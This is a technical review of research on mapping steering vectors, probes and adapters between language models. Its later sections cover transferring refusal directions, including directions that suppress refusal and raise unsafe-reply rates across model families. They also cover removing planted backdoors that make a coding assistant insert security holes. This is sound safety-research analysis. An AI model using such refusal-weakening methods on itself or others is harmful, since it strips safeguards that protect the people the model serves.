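The transferred vector moved Mistral's text in the intended direction for sentiment and emotion (anger versus joy), while the random vector left the scores near their unsteered level. Refusal also moved as intended. For social bias, the effect didn't rise steadily with steering strength, but the native vector behaved in much the same way. Kim and Han therefore attribute this to a problem with the bias direction rather than with the transfer. They may be right, but the test can't show that bias transfers, because it has no working native vector for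 comparison.

The maths direction did not improve Mistral's maths. Steering the model towards it made its answers more structured but their reasoning often worse, and steering away from it made the model stray from the task. The direction is the difference between the average hidden states on school maths problems and on questions about other subjects, so it probably encodes the topic of a question more than the ability to answer it.

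The random control in this study is weaker than it looks. The transferred vector is a weighted sum of Mistral's own anchor states, so it lies along directions in which those states vary, while a random vector spreads its length over thousands of dimensions that the model may hardly use. A fairer control would replace the shared coordinates with random numbers and convert them with the same formula.

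*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) transfers emotion vectors between three vision-language models (language models that also accept images) and, as a control, compares the fitted maps with random orthogonal ones. It fits some of the maps using images of neutral faces, which do not show the emotions to be transferred.

In the four ordered pairs that include a model called Ministral-3, the two models' own vectors for an emotion had almost no similarity. After mapping, the vectors steered the target selectively towards the intended emotion. The study then applied maps fitted on images to emotion vectors computed from text. The resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.18–0.29 with the target's own text vectors, yet they steered selectively both when added and when subtracted. These similarities are low but well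 above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

### Transferring a capability

Balasubramanian and colleagues pursue the more ambitious goal of transferring step-by-step reasoning and mathematical problem-solving. They start with two versions of a source model, one that shows the capability and one that doesn't. These can be the same model with and without a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, or a model before and after post-training, the later stage of training that teaches it to follow instructions and solve tasks. They run both versions on the same questions, subtract one version's hidden states from the other's, and reduce the differences to one vector per layer.

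Experiments usually reduce the differences to a single vector by averaging them. An alternative is to subtract the average and take the direction in which the remaining differences vary most. This is an odd choice, because subtracting the average removes what the questions have in common, and a direction of greatest variation has no natural sign. A search on a development set decides between the two methods.

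The vector $v$ passes through their low-rank map to the target, where they add it to the last token's state $h$ at every layer:

$$\tilde h = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} + \alpha\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad h \leftarrow \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{\tilde h}{\lVert \tilde h \rVert}.$$

The second step restores the state's original length, so the intervention only rotates the state towards $v$. When $\alpha = 0.1$ and $v$ is perpendicular to the state, the rotation is about 6 degrees.

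The table gives their two main results, as percentages of maths problems solved.

| | Qwen1.5-7B on MATH, vector from the 14B model | Qwen3-14B on AGIEval Math, vector from the 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.0 | 61.1 |
| Base model with the transferred vector | 20.1 | 71.3 |
| Post-trained version of the target | 18.2 | 67.8 |

A few small matrices and one vector per layer produced these large gains. Balasubramanian and colleagues find that the gains are larger when the target model has already learned more of the capability in pre-training, and that steering makes the model more likely to follow lines of reasoning that it could already produce and that tend to succeed. They don't claim that the vector carries mathematical knowledge from one model to the other.

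The vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the steps of any particular solution, but it can switch the model from answering at once to working through the problem. The vector in the first column comes from the contrast between these two behaviors, and the target model ran without any instruction to reason step by step. This kind of transfer therefore requires the map to get only one general direction right, which is much less than matching everything the two models represent about mathematics.

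The comparison with a post-trained model does not isolate the quality of the map. Testing that would require comparing the transferred vector with one computed from the same contrast in the target model. For the first column, it would also be useful to test the 7B base model with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. If the prompt alone gave 20%, a sentence of instructions could replace the vector. Some of the improvement could also come from format, for example if the steered model more often finishes with an answer that the grader can read.

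Balasubramanian and colleagues also report that transfer from small models to large ones typically gives larger relative gains than the reverse. The shared-features picture would suggest the opposite, because a small source model lacks some of the features of a large target. In Chen and colleagues' language test, vectors did transfer better from the larger model to the smaller one. Both results make sense if different factors limit transfer in different tasks. A language vector depends on an accurate direction for a specific language, while a reasoning vector depends on unused ability in the target, which larger models probably have more of. Preliminary tests between model families also gave consistent gains for step-by-step reasoning.

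### When the side effects transfer too

The steering test in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* covers the whole pattern of a vector's effects, including the unintended ones. If $v_y$ is the direction that most promotes word $y$, a small push $\delta$ changes that word's score by about $v_y^\top \delta$. Steering along the vector for "dog" therefore changes the score of any other word $y$ by about

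$$\frac{v_y^\top v_{\text{dog}}}{\lVert v_{\text{dog}} \rVert}.$$

If "puppy" has a similar vector, its score rises too, so the dot products between word vectors predict every side effect on other words. A rotation preserves dot products. If a single rotation turned each word vector of model A into the matching vector of model B, a steering vector transferred by that rotation would have the same side effects in B as in A.

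The fit is approximate in practice, so the side effects mostly matched, but not exactly. The controls include a random direction and a rotation fitted after shuffling the word pairs. The shuffled rotation is especially useful because it preserves every length and angle and removes only the correct pairing of words.

This test is better controlled than most tests on behaviours, but the task is also easier. A vector for one word is defined by its effect on the output, whereas a mean-difference vector for sycophancy or truthfulness may include components unrelated to the behaviour. The formula also holds only when the added vector is small, and useful steering often requires a large one.

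### Why steering may transfer less well than reading

Map errors at right angles to a linear probe's weight vector do not affect the probe's output, but every error in a steering vector reaches the target model's later layers. Fitting a map on paired states does not account for its effect on those layers, so an error that is small in squared distance can still disrupt them greatly.

A rough calculation shows how much such errors can cost. Push the state by a small amount $a$ along a direction $w$. The intended effect grows in proportion to $a$, so write it as $a\, g^\top w$, where $g$ describes how the behaviour responds to each coordinate of the state. The side effect, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero without a push and can never be negative, so it starts out growing with the square of $a$. Write it as $\tfrac{1}{2} a^2\, w^\top F w$, where $F$ describes how sensitive the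 model's predictions are to each direction. If every vector may cause the same side effect, the intended effect it can achieve is proportional to

$$\frac{g^\top w}{\sqrt{w^\top F w}}.$$

Now suppose the transferred vector is the native vector plus an error that doesn't influence the behaviour but does disturb the predictions. Let $r$ be the side effect of the error divided by the side effect of the native part, and assume that the two don't interact. The transferred vector then keeps a share

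$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r}}$$

of the native effect. An error that disturbs the model as much as the native part does leaves 71%. With three times the disturbance, 50% remains. The lowest share that Sadeghi and Becker measured, 44%, would correspond to an error with about four times the side effect of the native part.

The same formula explains how a transferred vector can outperform a native one, as some sentiment directions did in Qwen. If the native vector includes components that disturb the model without adding to the intended effect, and the transferred vector lacks them, the transferred vector can have a larger effect for the same amount of disturbance.

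## Experiments that transfer refusal directions and backdoor removals

Safeguards are a harder test of a map than sentiment or response language. Refusals and backdoors are rare in ordinary text, so neutral anchor inputs may contain little information about them. Partial success is also less useful, because people can reword a refused request. If an intervention cuts the share of harmful requests that a model answers from 37% to 20%, someone who tries ten wordings, each with an independent chance of success, still gets at least one answer 89% of the time, compared with 99% before.

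Any map that can transfer a safeguard can also help remove one. A linear map $M$ sends $-\delta$ to $-M\delta$, so if it transfers a vector that strengthens refusal, it transfers the opposite vector, which weakens refusal, equally well. Sudakov and colleagues warn of this misuse and recommend safety evaluations and access controls before anyone deploys their method.

Researchers usually have a safety classifier rate the model's replies to harmful requests. Garbled text is harmless, so damaging the model looks like success when an experiment aims to strengthen refusal and like failure when it aims to weaken it.

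### Strengthening refusal

Wang and colleagues trained one adapter on Llama-3.2-3B and another on Llama-3.1-8B to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, often as fiction. They used 10,000 harmful and harmless prompts written in this style. They then moved each adapter to the other model through maps fitted on general prompts. The table gives the share of 2,000 harmful prompts that received unsafe replies and the share of 221 harmless prompts that the model refused.

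| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, unmodified model | 31.3% | 36.9% |
| Unsafe replies, own adapter | 12.2% | 28.6% |
| Unsafe replies, other model's adapter | 16.4% | 20.4% |
| Wrong refusals, unmodified model | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Wrong refusals, own adapter | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Wrong refusals, other model's adapter | 14.5% | 4.5% |

The 8B model gave fewer unsafe replies with the 3B model's adapter than with its own. Its own adapter was probably a weak baseline, though Wang and colleagues present the result as transfer beating direct fine-tuning. Earlier in training, that adapter had reached 21.1%, about the same as the transferred one. Wang and colleagues used a batch size of 4 for the 8B model and 2 for the 3B model, and they report that much larger batches made the adapters less effective. In the 3B model, whose own adapter worked well, the transferred adapter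 did worse than the model's own on both measures.

The 8B model's adapter reduced unsafe replies by 8 percentage points in the 8B model itself and by 15 in the 3B model. The 3B model may be easier to push towards refusal, since its own adapter also had a large effect. Alternatively, the transferred adapter may make the model refuse more prompts of all kinds. The second explanation fits the results on the 221 harmless prompts, of which the 3B model refused 32 with the transferred adapter, 19 with its own and 7 with none.

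Transferring an adapter for an unrelated behaviour through the same map would show how much of the drop in unsafe replies comes from simply disturbing the model. This control matters because Wang and colleagues saw some models, particularly smaller ones, produce incoherent text after a transfer. Their refusal test doesn't measure ordinary abilities, such as answering exam questions.

Strengthening refusal transferred less well between dissimilar models, while weakening it sometimes transferred across model families. A plausible reason is that a model with a stronger safeguard still has to tell disguised harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar, which weakening refusal doesn't require.

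### Weakening refusal

Bello and colleagues transferred a refusal vector in both directions between Gemma 2 2B and 9B and report that it had the same effect as a native one. They averaged 15 replies at each steering strength, which is too few to show that the effects are equal. If the native vector left 20% of replies harmless and the transferred one left 50%, the difference would be less than two standard errors. A gap that large is less likely because the results agreed at several strengths, but a moderate one could easily go unnoticed.

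The score also measures refusal only indirectly, through harmlessness. When Bello and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge whether a reply was a refusal, it output "no" regardless of the reply, so they had it rate harmlessness instead. A reply that tries to comply but contains nothing harmful therefore counts the same as a refusal. Before fitting the map, they also searched for layers where steering worked in both models. The test therefore shows whether a map can reproduce a vector already known to work, which is easier than steering a model that nobody has steered before.

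Sudakov and colleagues ran a much larger test, with all 42 ordered pairs of their seven models and 687 harmful prompts from three collections. In their tables, "source" is the model they steer and "target" is the model that supplied the refusal direction, so a row with Llama as the source and Qwen as the target shows the result of using a Qwen direction in Llama. The table below groups their MATCHA results on AdvBench, the largest collection, by where the direction came from and where they used it. The figures are percentages of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply, so a higher figure means the direction suppressed refusal more.

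| Direction from | Used in | Pairs | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | another Llama | 6 | 81 | 69–90 |
| Qwen | Llama | 9 | 48 | 8–91 |
| Llama | Qwen | 9 | 38 | 23–66 |
| Qwen | another Qwen | 6 | 26 | 2–65 |
| Gemma | Llama or Qwen | 6 | 55 | 30–87 |
| Llama or Qwen | Gemma | 6 | 13 | 4–26 |

Transfer within the Llama family is strong and consistent. But transfer within Qwen is weaker than transfer from Qwen to Llama or from Llama to Qwen, so a shared family does not guarantee strong transfer. The low results in Gemma may be due more to Gemma itself than to the maps, since Wang and colleagues also failed to weaken its refusal with any transferred adapter. Comparing each result with the effect of the steered model's own direction would help separate these causes.

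The results from Qwen to Llama depend heavily on which Qwen model supplied the direction. Directions from the largest one gave 80–91% in all three Llama models, while those from the two smaller ones gave 8–49%. The smaller models' directions also did badly in most other models, so the directions themselves are probably poor. Some results also vary widely when the same map is retrained. For one pair, the average across repeated trainings was 37%, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

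Even for the good results from Qwen to Llama, Sudakov and colleagues had to tune the steering strength on the steered model for each pair, using a separate set of harmful prompts. When they kept the strength that suited the original model, these results fell from 80–91% to 10–43%, while those within Llama hardly changed. The map between families evidently produced vectors with the right direction but the wrong length.

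The paper concludes that MATCHA beats the other maps by a wide margin, but its summary chart omits the unstructured neural network that had done badly at retrieval. Averaged over all 42 pairs, that network did as well as MATCHA or slightly better.

| Prompt collection | MATCHA | Unstructured network |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 43.5 | 44.9 |
| HarmBench | 55.7 | 57.3 |
| JailbreakBench | 48.7 | 48.7 |

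MATCHA matches texts much better than this network but steers no better, so these results are not evidence that its blend of layers helps.

### What a backdoor removal involves

The coding assistant inserts a security hole when a prompt contains its trigger phrase. To build a removal vector, a researcher runs the model on the same prompts with and without the phrase, then subtracts the average state with it from the average state without it. Adding this vector at a middle layer moves a triggered state back towards its normal position, so the later layers produce code without the security hole. The phrase no longer triggers the backdoor, although the backdoor remains in the weights.

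In deployment, nobody knows which prompts contain the trigger, so the model has to run with the vector on every prompt. On prompts without the trigger, the vector shifts hidden states that were already normal, which can degrade the model's performance.

The map has to preserve both the direction and the length of the vector it transfers, because a modest error can make a backdoor removal fail entirely. Suppose the trigger raises one coordinate from 0 to 4, and the later layers insert the security hole whenever that coordinate exceeds 2. A mapped vector that subtracts 2.5 from the coordinate disables the backdoor completely, but one that subtracts 1.5 leaves it working every time.

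Most chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, but a backdoor exists only where someone has planted it. *TeleLoRA* (Lin, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) points out that one model's backdoor is absent from another, so researchers must plant matching backdoors in both models to run a transfer experiment. A researcher who knows the target model's trigger can compute a native removal vector there without a map. A map would be most useful when the trigger is known in only one model and the vector acts on something both backdoors share, such as the decision to write insecure code.

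### The main study and its anchor inputs

Oozeer and colleagues (2025) conducted the main study of transferred backdoor removals. According to Bello and colleagues, the study relies mainly on a nonlinear autoencoder, fits the map on the same data that defined the steering vectors, and reports mixed or negative results for affine maps. Sudakov and colleagues say that it maps between a single pair of layers and checks the map by replacing the target model's hidden state with the mapped one and measuring how much the next-token predictions change.

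Fitting the map on the data used to compute the vectors gives it direct information about the behaviour it has to transfer. This makes the transfer more likely to succeed, but success doesn't show that a map fitted on ordinary text would work. A nonlinear map might also learn to associate the two models' triggered states without any broader correspondence between the models.

The affine results, if Bello and colleagues describe them correctly, give reason for caution about linear maps. An affine map had trouble even when its anchor inputs covered the relevant behaviour, so neutral anchors can't fully explain the failure. But too few examples or a poor choice of layers could also cause it, so the result doesn't show that the relation between the two models is nonlinear.

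### Generating weight changes instead

*TeleLoRA* takes a different route to removing backdoors from new models. Instead of mapping one model's states to another's, Lin and colleagues train a network that looks at a model's activations and produces a change to that model's weights. The change takes the form of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method that corrects a large weight matrix using two thin ones. For a layer that computes $Wx + b$, the generator receives about 50 examples of the input $x$ from different texts and returns matrices $U$ and $V$. The layer then computes

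$$y = W(I + V^\top U)x + b.$$

Each type of layer has one generator, used at every depth and in every model. This is possible because the generator accepts states of any width, and reordering a model's coordinates reorders the generated correction in the same way. But this symmetry doesn't align the models. McCann's experiments suggest that separately trained models differ by arbitrary rotations, not by reordered coordinates, so the generator has to infer from the activations which directions to change.

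Lin and colleagues trained it on eight models, only one of which had a backdoor. For each model they used 1,000 questions containing either that model's trigger or a jailbreak prompt, paired with a clean model's answers to the same questions without the trigger or jailbreak prompt. They tested it on *mitigation llm instruct oct2024*, a public benchmark run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The benchmark has two models for training and 21 held-out test models, whose triggers entrants don't know.

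After the treatment, the backdoors still worked 59% of the time, compared with 66% for the entry with the best overall score. That entry had an MMLU accuracy of 0.58 on backdoored models, against 0.53 for *TeleLoRA*. The overall score, called fidelity, combines the two aims:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{MMLU}_{\text{after}}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{before}}},$$

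where ASR is the attack success rate. *TeleLoRA* scored 0.51, the best entry 0.52, and ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the pooled examples from all the models 0.45.

These figures don't fit the formula if they all describe the same models. With 59% of attacks still succeeding, the first factor can average at most 0.41, so a fidelity of 0.51 would require MMLU scores to rise. The average fidelity probably also includes clean models, which have no backdoor to remove and might score 1 on the first factor. In that case, it overstates the removal's success.

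A second experiment tested whether the generator can combine what it learns from different models. Lin and colleagues gave each of eight models five jailbreaks, then measured perplexity on the desired answers to all 40 jailbreaks. *TeleLoRA* scored 10.96, against 11.31 for separate LoRA training and 11.86 for pooled training (lower is better). The gain was small, and all eight models had been used in training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that a generator trained on Llama-3.1-8B also reduced jailbreaks in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 2 2B, which it was not trained on.

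*TeleLoRA* is only indirect evidence about whether backdoor removals transfer. The generator has no access to the hidden triggers or their effects, so it has probably learned a general tendency to ignore strange instructions in a prompt. Such a tendency could be useful, but it doesn't require two models to represent a particular backdoor in corresponding ways.

### What a convincing test would include

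A convincing test of a map would exclude the triggers from the anchor inputs, as the NIST benchmark withholds them from entrants. Otherwise, the map may have learned only to match the triggered states it was fitted on.

The researchers would also plant several backdoors, with different triggers and behaviours, in both models. They could then transfer the removal vector for each backdoor and test it against all of them. If the vector for the insecure-code backdoor also disables an unrelated backdoor, it is either acting on something that backdoors have in common or damaging the model. Random and native vectors would be useful controls too.

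Checks on ordinary abilities are essential because a backdoor can also stop working when the intervention breaks the model. The fidelity score includes one such check, on MMLU. A convincing test would add tasks close to the backdoor, such as ordinary coding for the coding assistant. Sadeghi and Becker caution that two interventions with equal side effects on neutral text can disrupt a specific task to different degrees.

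## How much paired data a map needs and where it stops working

An affine map from the 3,584-dimensional hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B to the 4,096-dimensional hidden states of Llama-3-8B has about 14.7 million coefficients. Fitting it takes far fewer pairs, because each pair gives a value for all 4,096 output coordinates. Each coordinate has 3,585 unknowns, so without a regularization penalty, 3,585 pairs determine the whole map if the source states are affinely independent.

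A map fitted on so few pairs would be useless, because it reproduces every accident of those pairs. If the pairs are independent and the states roughly bell-shaped, the squared error on new text is the error of the best possible affine map multiplied by about

$$\frac{n}{n - d},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the width of the source state. For $d = 3{,}584$, 4,000 pairs give nearly ten times the lowest possible error. About 7,200 pairs give twice the lowest error, and 36,000 pairs come within 11% of it.

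### Why tokens count for less than texts

Gorbett and Jana got about 1.55 million token pairs from 4,000 exam questions, more than 400 times the minimum. But tokens from one text share a topic, a language and a style, and each state also contains information about the tokens before it. A standard correction for clustered data gives the number of independent pairs that $n$ pairs are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_e}.$$

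Here $m$ is the number of tokens per text, about 390 in this case. For two tokens of the same text, $\rho_x$ is the correlation between their positions along the direction of interest, and $\rho_e$ is the correlation between the map's errors on them.

Suppose $\rho_e$ is 0.5. The language of a text is the same at every token, so $\rho_x$ is 1 and the 1.55 million pairs are equivalent to about 8,000 independent pairs. For a direction that marks commas, $\rho_x$ might be 0.01, and the same pairs are equivalent to about 530,000. A dataset can therefore contain plenty of information about punctuation but very little about language. Most of the concepts that people want to transfer, such as sentiment or refusal, belong to a whole text or a whole reply, so the number of texts is a better measure of how much data there is for them than the number of tokens.

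Last-token pairs can overlap too. Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 texts, but half of them are the first halves of the others. Even if all 12,800 were independent, an unpenalised map from LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose states have 4,096 numbers, would have an error 47% above the lowest possible. Sadeghi and Becker use a penalty that reduces this excess, but some of the error in their maps probably comes from having too few texts.

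### Why some maps need fewer pairs

A rotation needs less paired data than a general linear map fitted by regression, mainly because regression divides by the variance of the source states in each direction, which magnifies noise where that variance is small. Fitting a rotation involves no such division, and a rotation can't lengthen any vector. With too few pairs, the fitted rotation is still roughly right along directions in which the anchors vary. It is arbitrary along the others, but the errors stay bounded. A rotation in 3,584 dimensions also has only 6.4 million free parameters, about half as many as a general square matrix, but this matters less because determining a rotation exactly still takes almost 3,584 pairs.

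A low-rank map through 50 dimensions has 50 unknowns per output coordinate, so a few hundred pairs can be enough. Choosing the 50 directions requires no paired data because it uses each model's states separately. Sudakov and colleagues' best MATCHA settings also included a bottleneck of 256 to 1,024 dimensions, narrower than the states of any of their models.

A penalty also reduces the data needed, but it does so by weakening the map much more in some directions than in others.

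### What ridge regression shrinks

The ridge solution is $M = YX^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$. Divide both factors by the number of pairs and write $\kappa$ for $\lambda / n$, the penalty per pair. The matrix $XX^\top / n$ is then the covariance of the source states. Let $u_i$ be one of its principal directions and $v_i$ the variance of the states along it. Applying the map to $u_i$ gives

$$M u_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \kappa} \cdot \frac{YX^\top u_i}{n}.$$

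Without a penalty the first factor would be $1/v_i$, so the share of the unpenalised coefficient that survives is

$$\frac{v_i}{v_i + \kappa}.$$

With a penalty of 0.1, a direction with a variance of 10 keeps 99% of its coefficient, while a direction with a variance of 0.01 keeps 9%.

This changes a steering vector's direction as well as its length. Suppose a vector has equal components along these two directions, and the correct map would leave both unchanged. The ridge map keeps 0.99 of the first component and 0.09 of the second, so the vector's angle from the first direction falls from 45 degrees to about 5 degrees. Rescaling the result to the right length does not restore the second component.

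The effect is worst for behaviours that are rare in the anchor texts. Suppose refusing moves the state by 3 units along a direction that nothing else affects. If a fraction $p$ of the anchor texts lead to refusals, the variance along this direction is $9p(1-p)$.

| Share of anchors that lead to refusals | Variance along the direction | Share of the coefficient kept |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.25 | 96% |
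| One in 100 | 0.089 | 47% |
| One in 1,000 | 0.009 | 8% |
| None | 0 | 0% |

The map can therefore miss a behaviour that is absent from the anchors, even if both models represent it in the same way. In a real model, other features usually overlap with the refusal direction, so the anchors still have some variance along it. The map then treats the refusal direction according to how those other features correspond between the models, which may not be right for refusal.

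Removing the penalty gives rarely used directions noisy coefficients instead of small ones, because a coefficient's random error is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{n v_i}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $v_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. When there are fewer pairs than dimensions, the anchors don't vary at all along some directions, and the pseudoinverse maps these to zero. Wang and colleagues fit their maps on 1,030 prompts, so a random direction in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional hidden space would keep only about a quarter of its squared length before the map converts it. Useful directions probably keep more, because they tend to lie where states vary.

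The target's anchor states impose a similar limit. The formula for $M$ begins with $Y$, so every vector the map outputs is a weighted sum of those states, measured from their average. If none of them contains a trace of a behaviour, no mapped steering vector can contain it either. This limit may have contributed to the failure of Chen and colleagues' Hungarian steering vectors. Their maps had no ridge penalty, but stopping gradient descent after a limited number of steps has a similar effect on directions with little variance.

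The same shares show why a penalty reduces the data needed. The sum of $v_i/(v_i+\kappa)$ over all directions is the effective number of coefficients per output coordinate. If the $i$-th strongest of 3,584 directions has variance $10/i$, a penalty of $\kappa = 0.1$ leaves about 360 effective coefficients. A thousand pairs are then enough for a reasonable map, but it captures only the stronger directions well.

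### How much data the studies used

The amounts of data behind published maps differ by a factor of about 300,000.

| Study | Anchor inputs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Han | 300 prompts | 300 |
| Wang and colleagues (Command-V) | 1,030 prompts | 1,030 per pair of layers |
| Sudakov and colleagues (MATCHA) | About 1,000 prompts | About 1,000 per layer |
| Sadeghi and Becker | 6,400 sentences, halved and in full | 12,800 |
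| Gorbett and Jana | 4,000 exam questions | About 1.55 million |
| Bello and colleagues | General text | About 10 million tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | 180,000 web passages | Up to 92 million |

Most of these figures are amounts that researchers chose to use, so a successful transfer with 10 million tokens doesn't show that 100,000 would have failed. Finding out how much data a map needs requires varying the amount while keeping everything else the same.

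Kim and Han trained a classifier on four model families to detect which of ten behaviours a prompt relates to, then tested it on Mistral-7B in their shared anchor coordinates. Accuracy was 83.2% with 75 anchors and 84.3% with 600, compared with 10% for guessing. The number of source models mattered more. Classifiers trained on Llama, Qwen or Phi alone scored 78–80%, and one trained on Gemma alone scored 47%, while classifiers trained on any two source models scored at least 79%.

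Kim and Han's test shows that a small number of anchors can be enough when they cover the relevant behaviours, but it doesn't show that 75 arbitrary prompts would be. Of the 300 standard anchors, 80 come from safety tests, 40 from collections of toxic text and 20 from film reviews, and the behaviours include refusal, toxicity and sentiment. Some anchors come from the same datasets as the test prompts, although no prompt appears in both sets. Kim and Han kept this mix at every size, so the set of 75 included 20 safety prompts. They didn't vary the number of anchors for steering, which needs a vector in the new model's own space, whereas a classifier can use a set of similarities.

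### A formula for the number of pairs

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, give a formula for the number of pairs needed to detect a direction that two models share. They work with image and text models, mostly on medical scans and doctors' reports on them.

They reduce each model's vectors to $d = 64$ numbers and look for pairs of directions, one in each model, whose values rise and fall together. The difficulty is that with few examples, such pairs also turn up by chance. Random-matrix theory, which describes large tables of noisy data, predicts that with 64 dimensions and 200 examples, the best pair of directions between two completely unrelated models would have a correlation of about 0.93. With 2,000 examples, the figure is about 0.35. A real shared direction stands out from this noise only if the number of pairs exceeds

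$$n^* = d\left(1 + \frac{1}{r}\right),$$

where $r$ is the square of the true correlation.

In a collection of chest CT scans, the two strongest shared directions had correlations of 0.87 and 0.73. The formula gives thresholds of about 149 and 184 pairs for these directions, and about 775 for a direction with a correlation of 0.3. The theory assumes idealised random vectors, but it also worked on the real CT data, where its predictions of the squared correlations had a median error of 0.016 across 2,550 combinations of settings.

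Sun and colleagues also measured how well a transferred classifier works with different numbers of pairs. They trained it to recognise 18 medical findings from the hidden states of report text in a middle layer of Qwen3.5-9B. They then used ridge regression to map the vectors of CT scans into that layer's space and applied the classifier to the results. This is a probe transfer from text to images instead of from one language model to another.

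| Pairs of scan and report | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.687 |
| 100 | 0.727 |
| 200 | 0.754 |
| 400 | 0.782 |
| 1,600 | 0.809 |
| 5,994 | 0.824 |

The first few hundred pairs matter most. With 200, the method beat CT-CLIP, which scored 0.733 and was trained from start to finish on the scans and reports of about 20,000 patients. Even 50 pairs were useful, though this is below the formula's threshold for the strongest shared direction. Ridge regression probably works below that threshold because it relies mostly on the dimensions with high variance, whereas the formula applies to a search that weights all 64 dimensions equally.

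The formula can't be applied directly to maps between language models. A direction with $r = 0.5$ needs 192 pairs when the vectors are reduced to $d = 64$ dimensions, but 12,288 in an unreduced space with $d = 4{,}096$. But two language models that process the same text have much more in common than a scan and a report. In the CT data, the shared directions contained only 8% of the variance of the image vectors and 7% of the variance of the report vectors. It seems sensible to measure the correlations between two language models on a few hundred texts and then use the formula to decide how many more to collect, but the language-model studies in the table chose their sample sizes in other ways.

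### Alignment without any pairs

Researchers can sometimes align two models without paired data by matching the overall shapes of their clouds of vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) did this for text embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a whole text, usually from a model trained to place similar texts close together. Their method, vec2vec, trains networks to translate between two embedding spaces using different texts for each. The translated vectors must be hard to tell from real ones, return to the original vectors when translated back, and preserve the distances between the original vectors.

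Successfully learning a map without pairs is stronger evidence of shared structure than fitting a regression on pairs, because the training data doesn't show which vectors correspond. Unpaired methods are of limited use for transferring probes and steering vectors, since anyone who can run both models can easily produce pairs. They are more useful to someone who has only a database of stored vectors, such as an attacker trying to learn what the original texts were about.

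Sun and colleagues found that aligning images or sounds with text often fails without paired data. They tried a method that rotates one set of vectors to match the other on five datasets, and it worked only on COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs. Their measure is the share of candidates that lie closer to an item than its true partner does, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The method scored 0.012 on COCO, but between 0.44 and 0.54 on CT scans for all 56 combinations of image and text models.

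The method failed on scans because it compares distances. If the shared directions contain 5% of a model's variance, they account for only 5% of the average squared distance between two items. The remaining 95% comes from variation that the other model lacks, but it still affects the matching. Regression on paired data doesn't have this problem, because unshared variation doesn't predict anything in the other model.

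To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues stretched the shared directions eightfold, which leaves the correlations between the two models unchanged. They could then align all four datasets that had failed, after a further step corrected directions that came out reversed. Shrinking COCO's shared directions to a quarter of their size broke its alignment. The reversals occur because a symmetrical cloud of points looks the same when flipped. Real clouds are slightly lopsided, which is enough to identify the correct orientation without pairs.

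Text embeddings are probably easy to map by this account, because most of their variance reflects what a text means. The middle layers of two chat models may be harder, because their states also encode details such as position and formatting, and a few directions with very high variance can dominate the distances between states.

### Classifiers and unrelated anchor text

Gorbett and Jana measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when the anchors differ from the texts it classifies. They used five text-embedding models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Cohere. They trained a classifier on one model's embeddings, mapped another's into the same space, and applied the classifier to them without retraining it.

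Fitting the map on each task's own training texts led to little loss of accuracy. The four tasks were to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), the type of answer a question asks for (TREC), and the topics of news articles (AG News) and encyclopaedia entries (DBpedia). In 15 of 16 cases, the classifier was 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate on mapped embeddings than on the kind it was trained on. In the other case, Cohere's TREC classifier lost 5.8 points on Google's mapped embeddings.

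Gorbett and Jana also tested whether the classifier's confidence still separated the kind of text it was trained on from other kinds, which requires the map to handle texts unlike its anchors. For three of the tasks, the AUROC changed by at most about 0.05. For TREC, where a map fitted on short questions had to convert news articles, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.80 in one case and from 0.92 to 0.77 in another, and rose from 0.74 to 0.92 in a third. Accuracy on TREC is mostly intact, but the map clearly doesn't preserve the classifier's confidence structure there, contrary to Gorbett and Jana's conclusion that it does.

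A second experiment replaced SST-2 with MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It fitted the maps on unrelated text from Wikipedia and film reviews, then added 64 or 128 texts from the task. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three pairs of models.

| | TREC | MNLI | DBpedia | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 17 | 33 | 7 | 25 |
| Classifier on the embeddings it was trained for | 96 | 68 | 99 | 93 |
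| Map fitted on unrelated text | 61 | 56 | 67 | 79 |
| The same plus 64 task texts | 80 | 62 | 91 | 88 |
| The same plus 128 task texts | 84 | 62 | 95 | 89 |
| New classifier from 64 labelled texts | 58 | 50 | 68 | 81 |
| New classifier from 128 labelled texts | 81 | 53 | 85 | 87 |

These results partly support Gorbett and Jana's view that the relation between two models' output spaces is largely independent of the task. A map fitted on unrelated text does far better than guessing, so it captures a good part of a general relation. But using it lowers accuracy by 13 to 36 points, and the result is about as good as a new classifier trained on 64 labelled examples, so someone who can label 64 texts would gain little from such a map.

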